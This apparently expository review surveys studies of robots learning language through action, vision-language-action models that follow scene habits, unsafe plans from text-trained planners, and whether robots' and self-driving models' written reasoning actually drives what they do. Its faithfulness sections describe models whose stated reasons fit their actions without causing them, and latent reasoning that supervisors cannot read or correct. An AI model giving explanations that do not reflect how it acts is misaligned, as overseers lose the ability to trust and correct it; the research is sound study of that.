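Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology have come closer to what proponents of grounding want by building networks that learn words and movements together, without earlier training on text. For *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues recorded a robot arm handling coloured blocks. The 40 commands combined five colours with eight actions, such as grasping a block or moving it left. The network learned to predict what the camera would record, how the joints would move and which words described the movement. Training also pushed its vector for each sentence toward a vector computed from the matching images and movements, so each vector could influence the other.

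The researchers left some commands out of the training and tested whether the network could plan the movements for them. With 30 or 40 commands in total, it did well after learning 60% of them and poorly after learning 40%. When it failed, it usually planned a coherent movement for the wrong colour or the wrong action. Commands for similar movements had similar vectors, and the vectors were arranged in much the same way for every colour. Learning to move therefore shaped how the network represented sentences, as proponents of grounding would expect.

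Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested only the network's plans, not the real arm. They warn that the arm might not carry out the plans well, because an error of one pixel in the small camera image could put the gripper several centimetres off. In OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, Vijayaraghavan suggests that the work has potential for "more efficient, transparent, and safe models", but the experiments did not test safety.

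In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) let a simulated robot discover what commands meant. The robot had wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. In each trial it met two objects and received a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell". It earned one reward for carrying out the command and another, which the researchers call curiosity, for actions whose results changed its expectations. Whenever it achieved one of the possible goals, even if it wasn't the one commanded, a second voice named what it had done.

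Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands. The robots practised 60 of them and eventually succeeded in 85% of trials with the other 120. Robots without the curiosity reward did worse. A smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes gave 48 commands. Robots trained with this vocabulary practised 16 commands and succeeded in only 25% of trials with the rest.

Tinker and colleagues conclude that a larger set of combinations makes it much easier to generalise to new ones. Part of the benefit may come from extra practice with each word, because each colour appeared in about ten practised commands in the large vocabulary and about four in the small one. Either way, a robot that learns a word in only a few combinations may not learn what it contributes to a command.

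The robots also made a kind of mistake that children make. Children often say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" once they notice the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant "be near green pole" and vice versa. The robots learned these exceptions, lost them as they learned more regular commands, then recovered them. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker describes the result as "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". Jun Tani, the senior author, is more cautious and says that the robots "are not thinking like children".

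The two OIST studies show that a small network can learn words by acting and combine them in new ways. Neither study compared its network with one that had learned the same words from text, so they don't show which way of learning works better.

### How engineers build a VLA

Most robots that take instructions in ordinary language learn language first and action second. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, a language model trained on text scored how useful each possible step would be, and the system multiplied that score by an estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed at the step in the current scene. The language model might give the highest score to vacuuming up a spilled drink, but a robot without a vacuum cleaner would fetch a sponge instead. In 2023, Google's RT-2 combined language and action in one model by training a vision-language model to produce robot movements as tokens.

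*10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build such models today. They start with a trained vision-language model and collect demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot through a task while it records its camera images and movements. Each demonstration has an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer". The model learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from an image and the instruction, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. This method is called imitation learning. Unlike the curious robots at OIST, the model doesn't learn by trying things out and seeing what happens.

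Some VLAs divide each direction of movement into 256 steps and give each step its own token. This loses some precision and is often too slow for delicate work. Many newer VLAs instead use a second network, called an action expert, which takes the vision-language model's activations as input. It starts with random numbers and refines them into a short, smooth sequence of movements.

Training on the demonstrations can damage the model's original language ability. The action expert usually begins with random connections, and training it together with the vision-language model can overwrite what the vision-language model had learned. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, argue that robot data make the problem worse because they contain so little language. A demonstration with 300 frames contains 300 images and 300 movements but only one sentence. Engineers can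 protect the model by mixing ordinary questions about pictures into the training data, or by preventing the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model.

### When a scene gives the instruction away

People who collect demonstrations often repeat one task in one setting. When a cabinet is in view, for example, the instruction is nearly always to open it, so a model can predict the right movement without using the instruction. This is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but ignores information the task was meant to require.

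Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use information theory to show why demonstrations may do little to discourage this shortcut. The theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let v be the scene, l the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the scene is known, is

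I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene. The second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the action. Entropy can't be negative, so

I(a; l | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The instruction therefore can't add more information about the action than there was uncertainty about the instruction in the first place. Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove, and the instruction is "put the bowl in the drawer" in 98% of demonstrations and "put the bowl on the stove" in the other 2%. The limit is

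−0.98 × log₂(0.98) − 0.02 × log₂(0.02) ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits

A model that ignored the words and always chose the drawer would be right 98% of the time. If the two instructions were equally common, the limit would be 1 bit, and that model would be right only 50% of the time.

The limit is on the demonstrations, so a model trained on them will not necessarily ignore words. It starts with some knowledge of language, and training still penalises it for going to the drawer in the rare demonstrations where the instruction names the stove. But that penalty is small on average, and there is none if no instruction names the stove. If the model does ignore words, a test that pairs scenes and instructions in the same way as the training data will not reveal it.

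### Ignored words and habitual movements

By 2026, the leading VLAs completed about 97% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a model with no earlier robot training did just as well after training on LIBERO's demonstrations, so a high score doesn't require broad experience of acting.

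Lian and colleagues tested whether success on such benchmarks requires the instructions. They trained one model normally and another without any instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the normal model succeeded 47.8% of the time and the model without instructions 44.6%. On three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the model without instructions scored between 86% and 99.6%, within eight percentage points of the normal model. On the fourth group, where all ten tasks use the same scene, the normal model scored 97.4% and the model without instructions scored 9.8%, about what it would get by doing the same task every time.

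This shows that a model can pass many robot tests without instructions. It doesn't show that a normally trained model ignores instructions, because the model without them was a separate one, trained without any. The result on the fourth group suggests that models learn to use instructions when the training scenes allow several tasks.

*Unmasking the Illusion* shows more clearly how models use words by changing which words go with which scenes. In a simulated coffee-making task, a robot had to pick up one of two objects, one above the other. The instruction identified the object by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The models had seen every object and location during training, but the test paired them with instructions in new ways. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

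| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, had learned to move down when it received the word "red", because the red object had been at the bottom in training. When the red object was at the top, it still moved down. The same habit could explain its perfect scores for position, since "bottom" calls for a downward movement whatever object is there. The model scored 5% on both colours, so it was not ignoring the instruction. A robot that always reached for the upper object would have been right about one colour. Being-H0.5 mostly reached for the upper object, and π0.5 often stalled.

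*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits across a wider range of tasks. The researchers tested π0.5 in 381 trials, changing instructions or scenes so that a familiar movement was usually no longer right. In 69% of trials, the model carried out a movement it had learned for the original task or another task, or a mixture of familiar movements. In 27%, it did what the changed task required or came close. The other 4% ended in incoherent movement.

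The robot was still using its camera in many of these failures. In nine trials, the researchers swapped the target with another object and then moved both slightly. Each time, the robot followed the wrong object to its exact new position, so it was using sight to guide its hand even though it had chosen the target from habit. Chen and colleagues also took the internal state that π0.5 uses to choose a movement and replaced it with the state from another task. The arm then finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the control trials, but it never completed the other task.

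Some studies suggest that robots ignore words, while others suggest that words trigger fixed movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show that both happen, but in different models. They compared six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on tasks that involved picking up a named object. In one test they moved the object without changing the instruction, and in the other they asked for a different object without changing the scene. They used the place where the gripper first closed to determine what was controlling the arm.

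| What controls the arm | Where it goes if the object moves | Where it goes if the request changes |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's old place | The place of the object it usually picks up in that scene |
| The instruction | The object's old place | The place where the newly requested object was in its own training scene |
| The object's current position | The object's new place | The requested object |

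When the object moved, five of the six models almost always went to its old place, and π0.5 usually did. When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went where they always went in that scene. The three models from the π family, including π0.5, mostly went to a place they had learned to associate with the new instruction.

Chen and colleagues point out that in most LIBERO tasks, either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task. A model can therefore imitate the demonstrations perfectly while using only the scene or only the instruction to choose its movements. It is still unclear why one model comes to depend on the scene and another on the instruction.

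Zhang and colleagues then examined attention in π0.5. Attention is the operation by which a network's computation for one token uses information from other tokens. When they moved an object, the attention from its name followed it to its new position in the image, even though the robot's arm went to the old one. The model could evidently still locate the object.

In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the robot arm by two routes. In the first, the image tokens draw on the object's name, and the action tokens then draw on the image. In the second, the action tokens draw directly on the instruction. The researchers blocked each route in 200 trials with moved objects. π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 trials with both routes open, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. So the model was using what it saw, but the direct route often sent the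 arm to a remembered place instead. In familiar scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

Some of these failures have causes other than the pairing of scenes with instructions. A robot has to react quickly, so engineers often use a small model and low-resolution images. *Unmasking the Illusion* tested the effects of these choices by asking models to point to things in pictures. Reducing a model from 8 billion parameters to 2 billion lowered its score from 27.5% to 6%. Further training, which included many examples of locating objects, raised the small model's score to 29.5%, but giving it one low-resolution image lowered the score again to 7.5%. The extra training did not improve the small model's ability to plan a sequence of steps. A robot can therefore fail to find the right object because it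 can't see well enough, regardless of its concept of the object.

### Repairs

Chen and colleagues corrected the training data, arguing that a robot needs demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements and the robot can see which movement is right. In simulation, they made these by mirroring scenes and movements, so that "pick up the butter" sometimes meant reaching left and sometimes right. For π0.5, success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. This improvement came from more useful demonstrations, since both versions of the real robot learned from 400.

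Variety didn't help if the robot couldn't see what had changed. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the robot now had two different movements for what looked like the same scene.

Zhang and colleagues changed how π0.5 produces each movement without retraining it. At every step of refining a movement, their method measures how much each route contributes by calculating what the model would do with that route blocked. It then strengthens the route through the image and removes the direct route's contribution. In trials with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

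LangForce, the method Lian and colleagues propose, rewards the model during training when its internal representation of a movement contains information about the instruction that can't be inferred from the scene alone. This raised average success on four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. But making a robot depend more on words should help little if its problem is that words trigger habits, and a later comparison suggests that it can make things worse.

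*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison while testing another fix. The team first trained the action expert on images and movements without language, so that it learned to move before it learned to follow instructions. They then added language and trained the whole system. The table gives average success, in per cent, on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves objects or changes requests.

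| Model | Object moved | Different object requested | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| APT | 27 | 28 | 27 |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the request changed but worse when the object had moved. APT improved on both, though it still failed nearly three-quarters of the time.

In a second experiment, the same team isolated the effect of learning to move first by training two versions of the system to pick up and place objects, one with that first stage and one without it. On objects that neither version had seen in training, the version with the first stage succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 56% for the other. When the surroundings were also new, the rates were 58% and 34%. This is the best evidence here that learning to act can improve how a robot follows instructions. But only the action expert learned to move before it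 learned language. The vision-language model that supplied the words had already learned them from text and pictures.

### Adding action to language, or language to action

Proponents of grounding can fairly object that VLAs are a poor test of their idea. A VLA learns most of its language from text and captions, then copies a narrow set of movements that someone else chose. The developmental AI that Stefik and Price propose would instead build its language on what it had learned by acting. If a VLA moves down whenever it receives the word "red", that may only show what happens when engineers add movements to a model that has already learned language.

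The OIST robots fit the proposal better, and the curious ones did well on commands they had never practised. Their training also differed from a typical VLA's in how much information the instruction added to the scene. Each scene contained two objects, and six verbs could apply to either, so up to twelve commands were possible. If all twelve were equally likely, the instruction could add at most log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, compared with 0.14 bits in the example with the bowl. The robots practised only a third of the commands, which lowers the figure, but they could still rarely have inferred the command from the scene alone, so they had to use the words to earn their reward. Their success may therefore owe as much to the design of the training as to learning language through action.

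The limit applies regardless of how a system learned its words. A robot that learned "drawer" from scratch by opening drawers could still ignore the word if the task in every scene with a drawer was to open it. Children might also learn to ignore words if their parents only ever asked for one thing in each room, but most children hear many different requests in the same kitchen, and hear many of those requests in other kitchens too.

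Language can also help a model learn to act. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a robot's movements in ordinary phrases such as "move right 5cm", so that it could use language it had already learned. The model succeeded 52% of the time on robot bodies it had not encountered in training, while a leading VLA scored 0%. One explanation is that "move right 5cm" means the same thing for every robot, even though their joints differ. Language learned from text seems to have helped the model apply what it learned about action to new robots.

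So the evidence does not support premise 4 as it stands. Robots trained extensively in action still misread instructions that a person would find easy, and the improvements came from varied data and a suitable order of training. Building language on action from the start might still work better at scale, but nobody has compared the two approaches using the same tasks and the same amount of experience.

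### Whether text-trained planners miss physical dangers

Learning to act might matter more for noticing what an instruction leaves out, especially danger. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can plan safely for robots. One instruction was "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A plan that leaves the knife on the table follows the instruction, but the child can still reach the knife. A safe plan puts it in a drawer and closes the drawer.

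Each model received a written description of the situation, the available actions and the goal, but no list of dangers. The researchers defined in advance which actions were dangerous in which circumstances, so a program could check every plan. They tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest, yet nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

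Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among 18 openly available models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger, workable or not, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of these two figures. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, produced workable plans for 52.5% of tasks and avoided danger in 52%, which implies that about 27% of its plans were both. Larger models produced more safe, workable plans mostly because more of their plans worked.

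These results show a weakness in planners that have not learned by acting, but they don't show that learning to act would fix it, because the study included no planner trained that way. Three models that had not learned to control a robot still avoided danger in 71% to 81% of their plans, so other kinds of training can evidently help. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. VLAs also have trouble judging what is safe to handle. In an office-tidying test in *Unmasking the Illusion*, they sometimes picked up a computer mouse when they should have picked up rubbish.

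The kind of danger also matters. In the larger set of 12,279 tasks, 18% of the tasks that models most easily completed safely involved dangers to things such as privacy and social norms, compared with 40% of the hardest tasks. One planned delivery interrupted a church service. In another task, a cleaning robot poured liquid onto a rag to wipe a television, and a soaked rag could drip into the screen. A robot that had wiped many surfaces might know that soaked rags drip, but it would also need to know that water can ruin a television, which it could learn more easily from the manual. Experience of wiping surfaces would also not teach it to delay a delivery until a church service ended.

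## Whether embodied systems' explanations match their actions

Most of the robots described so far act on instructions without explaining what they do. To test premise 5, researchers need a system that acts and explains its actions, preferably with one network producing both its words and its movements. They also need a way to tell whether a stated reason caused a movement or merely fits it. The split-brain patient's remark about cleaning out the chicken shed fitted his choice of a shovel, but it wasn't why he chose it.

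### Early explanations from driving systems

Much of the early work concerned self-driving cars. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim and colleagues trained one network to predict a car's changes of speed and direction from video, and a second to explain them in sentences. The first network used visual attention, which gives each region of the image a weight, so the researchers could see which regions influenced the controls. They trained the second network to draw on the same regions, but it learned its wording from people who had watched driving videos and written down why the driver seemed to act as they did. The first network therefore determined which part of the scene an explanation was about, while the reasons came from onlookers, much as they came from outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research.

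The British company Wayve later tried two approaches. LINGO-1, announced in 2023, commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not steer the car, so it was explaining driving it did not control. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and produced both a commentary and the car's path, which people could influence with instructions. When one model does both jobs, its commentary can in principle report what caused the car's movements, but the model could also learn to do each job separately.

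In 2024, Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain of thought, in which a robot writes out its reasoning and then chooses its movements with that text as part of the input. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) write in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that when a person corrected the robot's text, the robot's success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

Nvidia applied the same idea to driving in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model writes a short "chain of causation", such as moving left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. A second network then plans the path using the model's activations for the images and the text. Nvidia used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the reasoning and make it agree with the path.

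### What a faithful explanation requires

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define faithfulness with the example of a fallen tree that blocks a car's lane. The car's text notes that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line permits crossing, and the car changes lanes. The text has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃). With o for the camera view and a for the path, a model that writes before it acts works like this:

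p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁, z₂, z₃ | o) × p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

Because o appears in the last term, the path can depend directly on the camera view, whatever the text. In a mechanistically faithful model, each part would depend only on the part before it:

p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

An experimenter can test this by overwriting the decision, which the definition writes as "do":

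p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

If the experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right regardless of what the camera shows. If the experimenter changes an earlier part instead, the model rewrites the later parts, and the path must follow from them.

Behavioural consistency is a weaker property that requires only that the scene, the reasons and the action agree. Foutter and colleagues argue that every mechanistically faithful model is consistent if a perfect judge checks the agreement and each part of the text follows sensibly from the one before. A consistent model may still be unfaithful, because it could choose the path from the camera view and write reasons that fit it. The table compares two cars, one that acts only on its text and one that acts only on its camera.

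| Camera view | Written decision | Car that acts on its text | Car that acts on its camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen tree | "Change lanes" | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |
| Fallen tree | "Keep lane", put in by an experimenter | Keeps lane | Changes lanes |
| Clear road | "Change lanes", put in by an experimenter | Changes lanes | Keeps lane |

In ordinary driving, both cars look equally faithful, and only overwriting the text shows which one acts on it. That car would hit the tree if its text were wrong. Words also leave out much of what steering requires, since "change lanes" doesn't give the distance to the tree. Existing driving models let the camera influence the path directly, so in practice researchers measure how much the text affects the path, not whether it alone determines it.

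An explanation can also be true even if it did not influence the action. A passenger who says the driver changed lanes because of the tree can be right, even though the remark came too late to affect the driving. An experimenter can test the explanation by removing the tree and seeing whether the car stays in its lane.

This second test matters most when nobody would guess the real cause. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes robots that had to pack burgers and then fries. They learned to start on the fries when they saw one burger left, so if there was only one burger at the start, they skipped it. These robots gave no explanations, but "the fries come next" would have sounded reasonable while leaving out the cause.

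### Changing a car's reasons

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both consistency and causation in a driving simulator. They first compared what each model wrote about its speed with what the car did. ORION, which answers questions about the scene before it plans a path, was the most consistent. Its text and movements agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, agreement fell as low as 13%, partly because the text kept calling for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl.

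The researchers then replaced ORION's text at every step of a drive along an empty road with a passage it had written while braking. ORION planned to travel less far in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense gave almost the same figures, 81.4% and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the reduction, to 0.85 metres. A passage that called for acceleration also made ORION brake, so the text affected the car, but not through its meaning.

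Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the text's meaning. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it slow down, and text that called for acceleration made it plan to go further. After 5.9 seconds with text about a car, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. As a control, the researchers reinserted each model's own text, and its planned path did not change. The meaning of the text therefore influenced Alpamayo 1.5 more than ORION, even though ORION's text matched its movements better.

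ORION is evidence against premise 5. The same language model produces its text and the vector that guides its planner, and its developers trained the language model and planner together, yet the written reasons do not explain how the car moves. Training may matter more than shared representations. Replacing the text had an effect three to five times smaller in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same basic design. Alpamayo 1.5 received extra reinforcement learning to make its text and actions agree, but it also had a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

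Nguyen and colleagues warn that the text may have less influence on real roads. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real driving, so the unfamiliar simulated images may have weakened its vision. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the text had less influence when something conspicuous was in view.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, reported less favourable results for four models, including ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. They changed the meaning of each model's text, for example by replacing a plan to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Because a model may react to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The remaining effect on the path was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

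They also removed objects that three of the models had given as reasons, using software that filled in the background and erased shadows and reflections. Each model then wrote new reasons and planned a new path. Overall, the researchers conclude that the written reasoning is only weakly linked to the driving.

However, blanking the cameras is a demanding standard for comparison, because a human driver would also react less to a bad reason than to sudden blindness. Text could hold a car back by 20 metres on an empty road and still affect its driving much less than everything the cameras show.

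The model's written reasoning affects its driving enough to be useful. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a junction where Alpamayo 1.5 was turning left. Its written reason for going was that the light for traffic going straight was green, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted the correct reason, the car braked.

They also trained a second network to predict, as Alpamayo wrote, whether its reasoning would turn out to be correct. When this network predicted that the reasoning was likely to be wrong, it changed Alpamayo's choice of words. The share of reasoning that an AI judge marked correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 simulated drives where Alpamayo had strayed furthest from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was too small to be statistically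 reliable. On the 300 difficult drives, the corrected text mentioned braking more than twice as often as the original, so general caution may account for part of the benefit.

### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tested whether improving a car's driving also improves the reasons it writes. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave different reasons and whether each version's reasons fitted the scene. The researchers also measured how close each planned path came to an expert's.

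Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when the reasoning also improved. But it often reduced error when the reasons given before and after training were similar and didn't fit the scene, and even when the reasoning got worse. A driver can get better at carrying out the same decision, so better driving with unchanged reasons reveals little about whether the reasons guide the car. If they do, it is harder to explain why the driving improved when the reasoning got worse.

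The researchers then built Pinocchio, a vision-language model that checks whether five pairs agree, and trained it on examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the pair. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a driving model, rewarding it for staying close to an expert's path and for passing Pinocchio's checks.

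They compared it with one model rewarded only for its path and another also rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning. The table shows the percentage agreement for each pair in about 20,000 German driving scenes not used in training.

| Pair | Path only | Path and expert's reasoning | Path and Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Description and justification | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
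| Justification and decision | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Decision and path | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, which are percentage-point differences in the last row. Pinocchio helped most with matching the text to the path, while the expert's reasoning helped more with describing the scene. The average path error of the model trained with Pinocchio was just under 4% higher than that of the model trained only on paths.

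These figures measure only consistency. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks while choosing its path without using the text. They also trained a model with a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, which is closer to their definition of mechanistic faithfulness. For that model, all five pairs agreed only 43.9% of the time, hardly more than for the model trained only on paths. Its reasons could still have had more influence on its driving, since Gemini judged only whether the two were consistent. Gemini also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both the training and the scores.

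To test how the models handled surprises, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to 66 scenes. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down, but it sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but it steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote about the hazard and braked.

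Over the whole set, that model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The claim that it was 1.6 times as responsive comes from this difference, which amounts to about five scenes against three. When text and path were scored separately, the model's path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its text was appropriate in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted well but its written reasons were not appropriate to the hazard.

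### Plans that a robot does not carry out

A robot's words and movements may also disagree because the robot is clumsy. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to begin each stretch of movement by writing its plan, what it had finished and what it would do next. On familiar simulated tasks, its written plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese when the next step was "pick up the soup".

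Their method, SEAL, checks movements before the robot makes them. After the model writes its next step, it generates ten possible movement sequences. SEAL simulates each one up to the point where the model would stop to write again. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then compares the predicted result with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With SEAL, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of practised tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket when it had only handled each one paired with something else, its success rate was up to 15% higher than with earlier methods. When the background and camera angle changed, SEAL succeeded 45% of the time and beat the next best method by more than 17%. The experiments used copies of the simulated world to predict what each movement would do, but a real robot would have to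 rely on a less accurate model of its surroundings. SEAL also can't help if all ten sequences are bad.

The researchers call any mismatch between a written plan and its result a lack of faithfulness, but this covers two different faults. Someone who says she is reaching for the soup and accidentally knocks over the cream cheese has given her true reason. She has not if she would have taken the cream cheese whatever she had said. To find out which fault a robot has, a researcher could change its written step from the soup to the butter. If the arm then heads for the butter, even if it misses, it is acting on its text, but if it still goes for the cream cheese, it is not.

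SEAL could make either robot more successful. It rejects movements that don't match the text, so the text helps determine what the robot does even if it has no effect on the robot's own network. For the same reason, SEAL would make the robot follow a mistaken plan.

### When the text matters to a robot

Two studies changed the text used by the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, with apparently opposite results. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten tasks in one simulated scene, where the robot could not tell from the scene alone which task to do. With correct instructions, it succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the researchers changed the objects named in the instructions, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", the robot's reasoning followed the wrong instruction and its success on the original tasks fell to 11.5%.

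Next, the researchers kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model had written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks. They had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the original rate, but the gap was 38 points. When the instruction was right but the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell to 76.5%, so anyone who can edit the reasoning to correct a robot can also mislead it.

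Karnik and colleagues corrected the robot's reasoning without changing its instructions. Its statements about whether it was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 trials, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

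They also checked whether the gripper moved as stated after the model wrote that it would grasp or release something. It moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. The rest of the time it barely moved. The 9.0% figure may be somewhat too low, because each text covers only the next ten small movements and a robot may write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still on the way. But this doesn't explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after texts about releasing something.

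The two results are compatible if text matters mainly when it supplies information the robot can't get elsewhere. In Trinh and colleagues' main test, only the inserted reasoning named the right object. In the other study, the instruction already named it, and the cameras could show whether the gripper was holding anything. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they named wrong objects in the reasoning across four groups of tasks. Success fell by 19.3 points where language alone determined the goal, but only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other groups. A test with 100 trials could easily miss a fall that small. A robot's written reasoning may therefore control which object it chooses without explaining how it uses its gripper.

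### Reasoning in activations

Some researchers now think robots should reason without words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "put the bowl on the plate" covers many small movements and doesn't give the wrist angle for any of them.

Their model produces up to two vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, before planning the next 16 movements. It never turns these vectors into text. During training, a second copy of the model, whose connection strengths are a running average of the first copy's, must also predict the right movements from the vectors. This encourages the first copy to produce vectors that another model can use.

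The model's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO, the test that moves objects and changes requests, was 64%, against 58% for π0.5. Most of the improvement came when objects had moved or the task had changed. The model also did better than π0.5 on seven of eight tasks with real robots and matched it on the eighth. Removing the vectors lowered success when objects moved or tasks changed, so the vectors evidently contribute to what the robot does.

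However, nobody can read the vectors. To study them, the researchers reduced them to points on a graph. In one trial, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The points first followed their usual path for socks on the left, then moved towards the area for socks on the right. This suggests that the robot updated its plan, but the researchers could interpret the graph only because they knew where the socks were. A supervisor who saw only the points couldn't tell whether the robot was about to pick up the socks or something it shouldn't touch, and couldn't correct its plan by editing a sentence.

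How much this matters depends on how much the text affected the system's actions. Replacing ORION's written reasons with vectors would lose little, because the meaning of those reasons did not control the car. Doing the same with Alpamayo 1.5 would remove text that people can read and correct to change how the car drives. In 2026, Chi-Pin Huang and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the system's plans are activations that can also be translated into words. Anyone who relied on the translation would need to know how accurate it was.

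## How a verbal report could be tied to internal computation

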